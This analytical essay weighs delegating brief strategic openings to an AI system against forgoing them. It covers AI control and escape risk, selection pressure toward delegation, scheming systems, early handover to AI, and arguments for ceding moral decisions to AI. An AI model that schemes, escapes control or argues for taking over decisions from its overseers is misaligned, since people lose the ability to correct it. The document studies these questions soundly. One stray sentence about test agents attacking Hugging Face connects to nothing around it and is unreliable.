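Suppose that a year-long pilot raises the share of untrustworthy systems caught from half to three quarters, but gives an untrustworthy C a one-in-ten chance of escaping control during that year. Running the pilot is then worth 0.83, compared with 0.79 for testing alone and 0.80 for never delegating. The pilot remains better than never delegating until the chance of escape reaches about 26 per cent. These figures depend on C behaving the same way in a small window as in a large one. If C would misbehave only when it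 had enough to gain, the pilot would add the risk of escape without catching any more untrustworthy systems than the tests did.

### Accuracy, values and reach

The model represents everything about C with one number, *p* or *r*. Herrmann and colleagues, in the decision-theoretic paper on delegating to misaligned AI systems, separate three factors. *Accuracy* is how well the agent's beliefs match the world. *Value alignment* is how closely its goals match those of the principal, the person who delegates. *Reach* is which decisions the agent can get to and what options it has in each.

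They use an example about rain to show that limited delegation doesn't require agreement. A woman thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent. Her adviser puts it at either 60 or 40 per cent, but she doesn't know which. She thinks the adviser is so underconfident that it will certainly rain if the figure is 60 and certainly stay dry if it is 40. Somebody will offer her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't know yet. She should let the adviser decide whether to buy it, because at any price she does at least as well as she would alone. Yet she will sometimes disagree with the adviser. If the ticket costs 90 cents and the adviser's figure is 60 per cent, the adviser turns down a ticket she would want to buy if she knew that figure.

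Such a disagreement does no harm while she delegates only bets on rain. But if she delegates every possible decision, one of them will depend on exactly this disagreement, and the adviser will choose worse than she would have. Herrmann and colleagues prove a general version of this, which shows that a broad mandate requires near-perfect alignment. If a principal would rather delegate every decision in a sufficiently rich set, then the agent must share any preference between acts that she would have if she knew what the agent believes and wants.

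An imperfect agent can still be worth using for particular decisions if it has access to more options. In another of their examples, Alice can open any of three boxes of uncertain value, while Bob can open those three and two better ones. Both reason equally well and want the same things. When they open only the boxes worth opening, Alice earns 0.67 per box on average and Bob earns 1.9. Even if Bob kept 1 from every box for himself, Alice would do better by delegating.

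In fast windows, the case for using C rests almost entirely on reach. The governments can't act within forty minutes, so the alternative to using C is doing nothing, and C could be worth using even if its judgement is worse than theirs. But reach also brings new dangers, as Herrmann and colleagues recognise. An AI system may be able to manipulate people in ways its principal can't, and may enter high-stakes automated negotiations that the principal would never have faced. If C spends its year probing B's networks, it will face decisions that a government without C would never have had to make, and some of them could start a conflict.

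So *p* can't be a fixed property of C. The same system might be safe when it answers an offer to sell computing power and dangerous when it can cut off a rival's data centres. Herrmann and colleagues' framework suggests estimating the risk separately for each kind of window, and delegating only where the benefit of C's extra reach outweighs the harm from its errors. Delegation might be justified for replying to the offer, even if it weren't for forcing terms on B.

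Herrmann and colleagues' framework compares the value of delegating with the value of deciding for oneself. It does not model what worries forgoers most, a series of decisions in which the agent's first action affects whether the principal can take back the second decision. They list sequential decisions as a possible extension. They also assume that people and AI systems have consistent beliefs and goals, which they accept is rarely true, and their scoring method covers only choices between accepting and rejecting a gamble. Their finding that a misaligned agent can be worth using is therefore most convincing where people can dismiss the agent afterwards, as in Alice's case, where Bob may take a fee but can't take the boxes.

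### The numbers nobody has

No government has given an AI system the kind of authority C would need, so there is no record from which to estimate *r*. To be 95 per cent confident that C's risk at each window is below 0.1 per cent, testers would have to watch it handle about 3,000 independent and realistic windows without a disaster. At one real window a month, that would take 250 years. Simulators could run 3,000 windows in a day, but the result would hold only if C behaved the same way in the simulation as outside it.

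The other inputs are not much better known. Markets and wars give rough estimates of *m*, but under rules or at speeds that may not apply to rival AI systems. Nobody can observe *q* directly, and the estimate would have to be precise, because in the model a *q* of one in 1,000 raises the forgoer's losses by half. The number of windows and the share that C could catch depend on what rivals build. The 30 per cent chance that C is untrustworthy is a judgement about a system that does not exist yet.

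We can't use the model to rank the two policies when the guesses are this wide. Suppose an average missed window costs between 0.01 and 1 per cent, and one opens every month. Letting every window pass then costs between about 0.1 and 11 per cent a year. Most people's guesses at *r* would fall well within that range.

The model can still show what someone has to believe to hold a position. A minister who puts the yearly risk of standing delegation at 5 per cent, and expects one window a month, can consistently support delegation only if the average missed window loses the country at least 0.4 per cent of its influence, or about 0.8 per cent if C catches only half. A minister who thinks a missed window loses 0.01 per cent would have to put the yearly risk below about one in 800 to support it. The two could then argue about a figure, or agree on policies without agreeing on the figure, since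 an inexpensive way of making C easier to dismiss would lower *r* on either view.

Other quantities are probably more important to estimate than option value. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica, where uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to count the benefits to people in other countries. Few such studies exist, so the result may not generalize. If it does, the governments would gain more from a better estimate of the losses from a year of missed openings than from a more refined theory of waiting.

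Better estimates might not change what people do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players could develop AI safely or unsafely. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a private risk capped at 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment. The data did not support the planned comparison between the risk levels, or a role for the players' own attitudes to risk. Early unsafe choices, opponents' behaviour and fear of falling behind explained the choices better. This result from a game does not prove that leaders would ignore a ninefold difference in the risk of disaster, but if they behaved like these players, they would give less weight to *r* than to whether a rival was ahead.

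## Does declining to act hand the outcome to the fastest delegators?

The governments can let B's forty minutes pass, but they can't make A do the same. People who favour delegating therefore argue that declining to act hands the outcome to the fastest delegators.

### Delegators grow and others copy them

The most general version of this argument comes from evolutionary biology. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection doesn't need genes. It works on any population that meets three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

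- **Variation.** Members of the population differ.
- **Retention.** Later versions resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread faster than others.

Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet all three, because companies adapt them to different tasks, build new versions from old ones and copy the designs that do well.

He tells a story, which he labels speculative, about how competition could then spread delegation. Companies first check their AI systems' work carefully. After months without a correction, they drop the checks to save money. They replace detailed instructions with open-ended goals, then give the systems what they need to pursue those goals, such as bank accounts, control over other AI systems, and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist lose ground to those that don't.

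The same pressure loosens the rules that the systems follow. A system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option that a law-abiding system has, and a few more, so it will tend to do better. Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it spreads at people's expense, whether or not it intends anything. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) counts a system as selfish in this sense if it helps people build AI that is more intelligent but harder to understand, since they then have less control over it.

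The larger the delegators' advantage, the sooner they would take over. Suppose that companies with a tenth of all business assets delegate widely and grow 5 per cent a year faster than the rest. The delegators would own half of all business assets after about 45 years, or after about 12 if their advantage were 20 per cent. Copying would shorten both periods, because many other companies would start delegating before they shrank.

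In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect similar pressure on firms and states. Firms that insist on strict human oversight could become uncompetitive, and states that rely on people for defence or economic planning could fall behind states that give AI systems more power. Institutions that might resist are also under pressure, because a company that profits from replacing people can spend the profits on influencing policy and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more of them.

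A person who only approves decisions still limits how fast they can be made. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, compares tool AIs, which give advice, with agent AIs, which act. It applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the slower steps come to take up most of the time. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system needs for a decision, no improvement to the rest can more than double its speed. Suppose the governments spend 30 of their 48 hours on analysis and 18 on conferring and approval. Even if C cut the analysis time to zero, they would still need 27 times as long as the window lasts.

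Gwern's example of where this leads is "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, people mostly chose among moves the program suggested. From about 2007, more and more victories came from human mistakes, including mouse slips, and people's contribution shrank largely to preparing openings.

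Chess is a good case for removing the person because the player wants only to win. The governments want concessions from B, but they also want to be able to change their minds later, and a chess program doesn't have to preserve that option for its user. Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are never worse than tools, because an agent can choose just to give advice and so can do whatever a tool can. He grants that this assumes the agent has learned when not to act, and the governments would have to assume the same of C.

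None of these writers measured how fast delegation spreads among companies or states. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues, points out that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Accidents, laws, a chip shortage or a public that stopped buying from the delegators could interrupt that progress.

### Armies that can't slow the clock

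Unlike a company in a fast market, an army under attack can't simply leave when the pace becomes too fast for it. In their War Room essay on human control, Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, illustrate the problem with an episode of *I Love Lucy*. Lucy and her friend Ethel have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. When they fall behind, they hide chocolates in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and tells the operator to speed up the belt.

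Hill and Gerras expect officers who must approve an AI system's decisions in a fast war to improvise in similar ways. They might approve decisions in bundles without knowing what each contains, or accept whatever the system recommends, like the Israeli officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each bombing target proposed by a system called Lavender and added only a stamp of approval. They might also change the system's settings without permission so that it handles more on its own. Each workaround relieves one officer but causes trouble elsewhere, because every part of the system depends on the others, while commanders see decisions arriving on time.

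Hill and Gerras reluctantly conclude that AI systems that kill without human intervention are probably inevitable. But their evidence counts more against half measures than against letting brief openings pass. An army that keeps a person in the loop when fighting at machine speed gives up control without having planned to. It could avoid that by delegating openly or by staying out of contests that move so fast.

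The second choice is available only for some windows. The governments can let B's collapse pass because it is a chance to gain something. If A attacked the governments' power stations, they would have only a few minutes to stop the attack and could not sensibly decline to act. The case for delegating is much stronger for defence than for seizing openings, though a system that can do one can often do the other.

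The US Department of War (2026) does not draw that line in its memorandum of 9 January. In it, Hegseth tells the armed forces to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants soldiers to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A monthly board can waive any requirement not set by law, and the memorandum lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles. One of its projects is to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

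Hegseth gives no estimate of either risk and does not define imperfect alignment. Much of the memorandum is about how soon soldiers get a new model, which is a separate matter from how much a model may do on its own. An army could update its models every month and still forbid them to fire. But frequent updates leave little time to find out whether any model deserves more authority. In the simple model of waiting, delegating was still not justified after a year of tests that caught half of the untrustworthy systems.

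The memorandum also changes the choice for other countries. Their leaders now know that at least one very strong army intends to delegate to AI quickly, and those who were inclined to let brief openings pass will worry more about how that army will use them.

### Where speed alone wins

Experiments with AI shoppers suggest that the reward for speed can be very large. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft. AI agents acting for customers searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' own agents, and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as outdoor seating, and the researchers scored each purchase as

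*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

Here *P* is the price, *V* is what meeting the whole need is worth to the customer (twice the average price of the items), and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise.

If the items cost $20 on average, *V* is $40. A complete meal then has a net value to the customer of $16 if it costs $24, and $24 if it costs $16. A $15 meal at a restaurant without the outdoor seating is a loss of $15. A sensible agent would therefore compare several offers, but every model had a severe bias towards the first proposal it received. Bansal and colleagues report that this gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

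When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found. The researchers suspect that agents that see more businesses contact more unsuitable ones, then accept poor offers from them because those offers arrive early.

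In such a market, a business that has a person write its offers will lose to one whose agent replies at once, even if the person's offer is better. This is a small example of people who decline to delegate losing to those who delegate for speed. But the advantage comes from a fault in the buyers' agents, and it would disappear if they waited five minutes and compared all the offers. The customers, who had also delegated, were the ones harmed by the haste. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may already compare offers more carefully.

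The other parties can't remove the advantage of speed in the forty-minute case by agreeing on rules, because B stops being vulnerable once it has restored its backups.

Being quick also doesn't help much if the other side's system is better. In the Microsoft market, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the search gave them the three most suitable businesses. Qwen3-14b, a smaller model, sometimes stopped before paying or bought things without any criteria for choosing them. In 2025, Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues published tests in which language models bargained with each other as buyers and sellers. Users' deals differed greatly depending on which model represented them, and some models overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. A government with a second-rate C could lose more by bargaining than by staying away, since a system with the power to bind its principals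 can bind them to a bad deal.

Figures from real conflicts are available in computer security. When a software company releases a patch for a flaw, attackers can study the patch to find the flaw, then exploit it against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, estimated that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw after its patch came out in 2018 and 2019, 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and five days in 2023. A company that installs patches once a month would have had about a month to spare at the 2018–2019 average, but could be open to attack for up to 25 days at the 2023 average. The interval has probably shortened since then, as AI systems have become better at finding and exploiting flaws.

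Here, people who insist on deciding each case themselves do lose to faster opponents, but they only need to delegate narrow authority. A computer that installs software fixes automatically has standing permission to change only its owner's software, and the owner can usually reverse the change.

### Delegators that hurt themselves

An automated system can do a lot of damage quickly, even with narrow authority. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty automatic update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

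Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, did worse. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange opened a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had rewritten its software to take part from the first day. A technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and that server ran an old function that kept sending orders when it should have stopped. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before trading began, but nobody acted on them.

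Over the next 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made about 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies. Staff looking for the fault removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and the problem got worse. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Investors rescued it within days, and it merged with a rival the following year.

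Gwern does not find this surprising. He argues that a high-frequency firm can't keep many people in its decision process and stay profitable, so when something breaks, people struggle to find the problem before the losses mount. Knight's 45 minutes of helplessness gave its rivals' machines a brief opening, and much of what it lost became profit for the traders on the other side. Investors who weren't trading that morning missed the profit but lost nothing.

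People who stay out sometimes fare worse than this. On 6 May 2010, at 2.32 p.m., an American mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

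The Dow Jones average was at one point down almost 1,000 points that day, about 9 per cent. Prices began to recover after the futures exchange's computers halted trading for five seconds. American regulators found that more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their value a few minutes before. Many of those trades were for ordinary investors. The exchanges later cancelled them, but a missile strike or a leaked password could not have been reversed in this way.

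Many automated traders stopped trading when prices began to fall. Their caution protected them but made the crash worse by leaving fewer buyers for everyone else. Something similar could happen if many governments stood aside at once during a crisis between A and B.

Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, but the test agents attacked it anyway. Cases like this weaken the argument for delegating because they make the delegators look less competent. They also weaken the argument for letting openings pass, since staying out offers less protection than it seems to.

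None of these disasters stopped people from delegating. Competition eliminated Knight, a careless delegator, but the firm that merged with it was also a high-frequency trader. After the 2010 crash, regulators added more automatic pauses and price limits, and machines went on trading.

Delegation could spread even if it did worse than caution on average. Suppose 100 delegating companies grow 5 per cent a year faster than cautious ones, but one in twenty goes bankrupt each year and loses everything. After ten years about 60 are left, each 63 per cent larger than a cautious company that started at the same size. Together, they own about 2.5 per cent less than 100 cautious companies would. But someone who looks only at the survivors will see 60 successes and probably copy them.

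### Who has won when a delegator wins?

Delegators who can't control their AI system don't control what it gains. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose out even if no AI system ever rebelled. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that depend on oil revenue need their citizens less and can ignore them more easily. If AI systems supplied a state's revenue, army and administration, the state could win every contest with its rivals and still stop serving its own people.

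Kulveit and colleagues predict that people who resist delegating will lose their place to people who delegate, and that those who delegate will later lose their influence. Their predictions therefore support both sides of the dispute.

Those who let a decisive opening pass may still have something to fear, even though the delegators don't win either. Suppose A belongs to a rival government and will take any opening that C doesn't. The table shows who would be in charge afterwards.

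| The governments' choice | A obeys its owner | A does not obey its owner |
|---|---|---|
| Forgo | A's owner | A |
| Delegate to a loyal C | The governments or A's owner | The governments or A |
| Delegate to a disloyal C | C or A's owner | C or A |

If the governments forgo delegation, they never end up in charge. If A is disloyal, its owner loses too, but that does not help anyone else. If every system had a 70 per cent chance of being loyal and C won half of the contests, the governments would have a 35 per cent chance of staying in charge by delegating and none by forgoing.

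The argument that delegators don't win either is more useful before anyone has delegated. If A's owner came to believe that A would not obey, he would no longer have a reason to give it authority, and both sides could keep what they had. The argument is also stronger when the opening is minor, because someone who lets it pass then keeps nearly everything whether or not A is loyal.

### Can slow people copy fast rivals?

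Mathematicians can sometimes use an argument called strategy stealing to prove that the second player in a game has no winning strategy, without working out any good moves. In noughts and crosses, for instance, an extra mark never hurts the player who made it. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could put a mark anywhere and then follow that strategy as if she were second. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

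In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano borrowed the name for an assumption about AI. It holds that whatever an AI system with its own goals could do to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size could do something analogous and gain about as much influence. If so, people who began with 99 per cent of the world's resources would end with about 99 per cent of the influence.

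Christiano has in mind flexible influence, like money or security, which people can acquire before they know what they want it for. This flexibility makes the case for delegating most attractive, because C would take openings at machine speed and people would decide at their own pace how to use what it had gained.

The governments can't copy A's strategy by themselves because it depends on acting within minutes. They can copy it only through C, and only if C leaves its gains under their control. Wei Dai raised a deeper difficulty in comments on Christiano's post. An AI system that respects people's wishes will also respect their mistakes, such as failing to understand a complicated plan. If C is limited to plans the ministers understand, it can't match A's best ones, but if it can use others, the ministers have to take them on trust. Dai called this a fundamental tension between deferring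 to people and competing successfully.

Christiano replied that he meant something closer to "make me money, and make sure I remain in control of the company" than to "start a car company". People often can't tell whether they are in control, so he wants the system to act on what they would prefer after thinking it over. That would remove the tension if C could judge their considered preferences well. But nobody could check its judgement during a brief opening, and if C was wrong about what counted as staying in control, the ministers might not find out afterwards either.

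The assumption can also fail when both sides have equal skill and speed. The noughts and crosses argument works because one player's win is the other's loss, and both want to win equally. But rivals with powerful AI systems can both lose. Suppose the governments and A are equally strong, and either can launch an attack with a 60 per cent chance of victory and a 40 per cent chance of ruining both. If nobody attacks, each has an even chance of winning. A cares only about winning, so it will attack.

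The governments value victory at 1, life under A at 0.7 and ruin at 0. Their expected value is 0.6 if they attack first, 0.42 if they wait for A to attack, and 0.7 if they give in at once. So they give in, even though they have the same weapon as A and can move first.

Delegating would not save the governments. A faithful C would make the same calculation and give in on their behalf. Only a C that cared less about ruin than they did would hold out, and they would be foolish to want one unless A was certain to believe the threat and back down. In this example, the governments lose because they care about survival, and acting faster would not change that.

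Christiano thought that people could also lose influence by giving their resources to an AI system that seemed a good choice at the time but did not share their aims. This concerned him more than people opting out of competition. His remark was about the long-run future, but the same difference applies to brief openings. People who opt out get a smaller share of what is still to be won, while people who pick the wrong system can lose what they already have.

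### When the charge of conceding is right

Those who let an opening pass concede the outcome if the opening is decisive and somebody else is ready to take it. Nobody else could use the American atomic monopoly, but A caused B's collapse and is probably still watching. If A had exhausted itself in the attack, the forty minutes might pass without a winner. Governments may not be able to tell whether an opening is decisive, but they can often work out in advance who else could reach it in time, and they have much less to fear from passing up openings that nobody else can reach.

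Minor windows can add up to the same result, but only if the gains compound faster than others can catch up. A rival that pulls 5 per cent further ahead each year is 63 per cent ahead after ten years. If the others can close half the gap each year, its lead never grows much beyond 10 per cent. Hendrycks gives the example of Microsoft, which caught up by copying after Google's Chrome overtook Internet Explorer. Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

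Those who let brief openings pass can copy a rival's inventions in this way, and perhaps buy them, but they can't copy a shutdown switch that A has installed in B's data centres. If the rival's advantage is that it lets AI make decisions, they can copy it only by delegating to AI too.

The outcome passes to the fastest delegators themselves only if their AI systems also stay loyal. A minister who warns that a rival government will rule the world through its AI assumes that the rival's hastily armed systems will obey it. If he is right, a C that his own side had tested for longer would probably obey too, and he has a good argument for using it. If he doubts that C would obey, he should also doubt that A would. He may still fear a decisive window, but then the winner he has to fear is A itself, and sending C after it would add a second system that nobody controls.

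## Could handing over early, on purpose, be safer than waiting?

Most people who want to delegate quickly worry about losing to a rival. Some researchers worry mainly about losing control of AI and still favour handing over early, including Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, who give their reasons in Redwood Research's essay on deferring to AI systems. The handover they have in mind is much larger than letting C act for forty minutes. AI systems would do nearly all the work of building their successors, dealing with outside threats and choosing a strategy. They write that rushing this would carry huge risks and that more time would be highly preferable. They favour a rushed handover only for a developer who can't get more time.

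### Decades of work in a few months

The argument assumes a careful AI company that is 1 to 12 months ahead of a reckless rival. Before the rival catches up, the company has to work out how dangerous its systems are, train successors it can trust, negotiate with the rival and with governments, and keep its leaders informed. Much of this work is hard to check. A negotiating strategy, for example, can't be tested in advance the way a program can.

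Supporters of the argument have put rough numbers on the problem. Suppose the rival is three months from having AI systems that improve their own software faster and faster, without needing new chips. Suppose also that people would need 25 to 125 years to do the careful company's work. It would then have to go 100 to 500 times faster than people can. The supporters estimate that AI systems with roughly human-level judgement could manage that:

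| Source of speed | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems think faster than people | 50 | 50 |
| 100,000 AI workers replace 1,000 people | 10 to 20 | 500 to 1,000 |
| They work around the clock | 3 | 1,500 to 3,000 |

A hundred times as many workers produce only 10 to 20 times as much because of diminishing returns. Better coordination might raise output further.

The table probably overstates the speed. Greenblatt and Stastny's figure for AI systems, perhaps 50 times "effective speed", may already include nights and weekends. Amdahl's law is a bigger problem. If 1 per cent of the work has to happen at human speed, for instance because a government has to reply, a speed-up of 1,500 times falls to about 94. To reach 500, the company could leave no more than about one part in 750 of the work at human speed.

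Elsewhere in their essay, Greenblatt and Stastny use a much lower figure. They prefer a weaker system that works 20 times faster than people to a stronger one that works 500 times faster, because people's own preparations will take months anyway. But at 20 times human speed, a month yields less than two years of work. If the job really takes decades, the weaker system would first have to gain more time, for instance by sabotaging the rival or making a deal with it. Greenblatt and Stastny do expect such systems to gain time.

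The company could keep people in charge by having them check everything, but those people would have to read the research, learn the new techniques and develop a feel for them. Supporters of an early handover think this is roughly as hard as doing the work. They guess that tools such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge might allow people to safely speed up the work tenfold. The company would then get two and a half years of work done in three months, between 2 and 10 per cent of what it needs. They conclude that the company should let the systems proceed without waiting for approval.

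### Why weaker systems

Without checks, the company is safe only if its systems aren't *scheming*, which means behaving well while secretly pursuing goals of their own. Weaker systems are worse at hiding their reasoning, recognising tests and colluding, so a clean test record is better evidence about them. They are probably also less likely to scheme, though nobody knows how that tendency changes as models grow. If the company stops training sooner, it has more of its lead left for testing, and a thief would get a weaker model.

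Greenblatt and Stastny would therefore hand over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, whose thinking is no better than that of top human experts. These systems might still run more than 30 times faster than people, and they could later decide whether to trust stronger systems. Much weaker systems would be no use, because strategy is hard to split into small pieces for a mediocre worker.

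The systems don't have to be perfect at the start. Greenblatt and Stastny hope for a "Basin of Good Deference", a starting point good enough that each generation makes the next one wiser and more trustworthy. Suppose the first generation has 100 faults. If each new generation has a fifth fewer than the last, 11 remain after ten generations. If each has a fifth more, there are more than 600. Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but less sure how easily a company could reach it. They guess that after a good start, the systems would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead. A good start assumes that nobody has handed power to a scheming AI, and ensuring that may be the hardest part.

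Delay can also push a company towards more dangerous models. Suppose the job would take people 25 years, or 300 months. With three months left, the company needs to work 100 times faster than that. If it spends one of those months on more tests, it needs to work 150 times faster. If its models can't manage that, and training better ones takes another month, it needs to work 300 times faster. Greenblatt and Stastny worry that developers will put off a handover because it sounds frightening, while they go on training stronger systems.

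Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen don't claim that a plan of this kind is safe. In their rough notes for a company in this position, summarised in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, they write that the most likely outcome is arguably still a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. Greenblatt and Stastny think that with little enough time left, it could make sense to defer to systems that are probably scheming. That would be right only if every alternative were worse, and the company would be judging its own alternatives under pressure.

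### What an early catastrophe rules out

If the company hands over in the first month and its systems turn out to be scheming, people lose the chance that something in the following months might have saved them, such as an agreement with the rival, government intervention, or a setback for the rival. The argument for early handover assumes that a catastrophe in month one is no worse than one in month six, which its supporters concede is a mistake.

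In an invented example, handing over today carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, whether from the company's systems or the rival's. Handing over in five months would carry a 25 per cent risk, because the rival would be closer and everyone more rushed. But in each of those months there is a 5 per cent chance that an agreement, government action or a setback for the rival removes the threat. The chance of that happening within five months is about 23 per cent, which brings the overall risk of waiting down to about 19 per cent, so waiting is slightly safer. If the monthly chance is only 2 per cent, the risk of waiting is about 23 per cent and handing over now is safer. The two choices are equally risky when the monthly chance is about 4.4 per cent.

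The case for letting brief openings pass rests on the same reasoning. If the governments ignore B's forty minutes of weakness, they lose the concessions but can still benefit from a later treaty, a mistake by A or a better-tested C. If they give power to a disloyal C, none of these may help them. This is a version of the option value that Arrow and Fisher found in leaving a forest standing.

The two sides differ about what follows a missed opening. Greenblatt and Stastny consider a company facing one deadline, after which a reckless rival may cause an irreversible catastrophe. In that situation, waiting can also make rescue impossible. Most brief openings involve no such deadline, so a government could accept the argument for early handover and still refuse to let C seize minor advantages.

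The argument also depends on several other assumptions:

- **The leader is careful.** Greenblatt and Stastny describe leaders who would rather have a 90 per cent chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30 per cent risk of an AI takeover, than a 20 per cent chance with no risk. Such leaders might hand over and then ignore their systems' advice to slow down.
- **Nobody inside seizes power.** A system with good strategic judgement could help a chief executive or a government mount a coup. Human checks don't prevent this, because the people in charge can change the checks.
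- **Scheming grows with scale.** Larger models may learn from fewer and better examples, which could make them less likely to scheme. The company would then have less reason to prefer a weaker one.
- **A system that isn't scheming is basically on people's side.** Its goals might instead conflict with theirs in ways that it hasn't yet worked out. Better reasoning would then make it more dangerous.
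- **The work really is 100 times too much.** Nobody has derived that figure from evidence. If the company needed a speed-up of only 10, people might be able to check the work.

The threat of theft is a reason to hand over early, since a rival that stole a stronger model would quickly eliminate the company's lead.

The roadmap also considers an option very close to forgoing, which Greenblatt and Larsen call "self immolation". The company stops making its systems more capable, lets competitors overtake it, spends everything on safety research, and gives the results to whoever is ahead. This would show governments that it was serious. Greenblatt and Larsen warn that the obvious objection, that a reckless rival wouldn't use the results, may be self-serving. They think it might well be obvious in hindsight that being overtaken was the right choice, but that a chief executive would be quite unlikely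 to allow it.

### Trust too early, decisions too late

In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo predicts that company leaders will hand over trust too early and decisions too late. The result could be a "worst of both worlds" period, when AI systems control their own data centres, are free to improve themselves, and could take over if they tried, while people still insist on approving decisions that the systems would make better and faster. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* reports a similar prediction by Greenblatt and Larsen, who expect companies to make no deliberate handover. Companies would keep building stronger systems until people were too slow to follow events, and the systems would then be in charge without anyone having decided it.

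The governments would be in this position if they gave C access to B's networks all year but made it wait for a duty officer's approval, because they would run the risk of a disloyal C and still miss many of the windows. In the simple model of monthly windows, a C that carries a 2 per cent yearly risk and catches only half the windows leaves the governments slightly worse off than if they had never built it.

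Kokotajlo adds that such a period might make sense, because there can be good reasons to trust a system and still not let it decide. He compares it to a non-profit's board choosing a chief executive. The board could trust a candidate never to lie to it or resist dismissal, and still be wrong to put her in charge because she might take bigger risks than it wants. Similarly, ministers might accept an honest C as an analyst but not as a negotiator.

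Kokotajlo wrote that, to a first approximation, people should hand over trust only to trustworthy AI. Someone who co-wrote the deference essay disagreed in the comments. He thought it very plausible that people should hand over trust even when there is a serious chance that the systems are scheming, because the alternatives could be worse. He also thought that a lack of wisdom, or a failure to really try at tasks nobody can check, might be a bigger obstacle to full decision handoff than the pursuit of power. Kokotajlo replied, "Don't normalize handing off trust to untrustworthy AIs!" He added that he had also allowed for worse alternatives, and that the two didn't disagree much in substance.

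The remaining disagreement is about what researchers should say in public. If they call a desperate handover reasonable, companies that aren't desperate may cite them, but if they call it unthinkable, a company with no better option may drift into it without preparing.

### Handing moral decisions to AI

Greenblatt and Stastny want the AI systems to keep taking orders from some group of people, who would keep the long-run decisions about values. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should eventually hand over most of those decisions too. Its pseudonymous author wrote it as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation.

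The essay gives three reasons to expect better decisions from AI. Developers can train it to be honest and compassionate, whereas evolution shaped people without regard for morality. It could also become much more intelligent than people, and act quickly enough to keep up with very fast technological change. But Bentham's Bulldog wants to hand over only to systems that examine moral arguments and change their minds in response. Nearly every past society made terrible moral errors, so a system that preserved today's values forever would probably preserve some errors.

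Disagreements between moral theories could matter a great deal when vast resources are available. *Totalism* holds that a population is better the more welfare it contains. *Critical-level* theories subtract some minimum from each person's welfare before adding it up. Suppose one future has a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each, and another has 100 million people with a welfare of 100 each. For a totalist, the small population is worth 1 per cent of the large one. On a critical-level theory with a minimum of 10, the small population is worth 9 billion and the large one minus 9 trillion. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people are unlikely to work out which theory is right, and probably wouldn't act on the answer if they did.

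Bentham's Bulldog would still wait a long time. The essay argues that before people hand over the most critical decisions, they should have strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming. Professional philosophers could judge whether the systems are better at philosophy than people. The systems should also have stable preferences, which current ones lack, and a good record in lower-stakes jobs such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog would hand over before alignment is solved only if the alternative were worse. The essay therefore gives the governments no reason to let C act now, but it opposes a permanent refusal and warns that short-term measures against handing over could make a handover less likely ever to happen.

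One worry is that people would lose their say. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people could keep control of the solar system while AI decided how to use the rest of the universe, which few people care much about. Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that having a say matters for its own sake. Children can't vote, and nobody asks the public to choose which cancer treatments to develop, so the quality of the decisions may be what matters.

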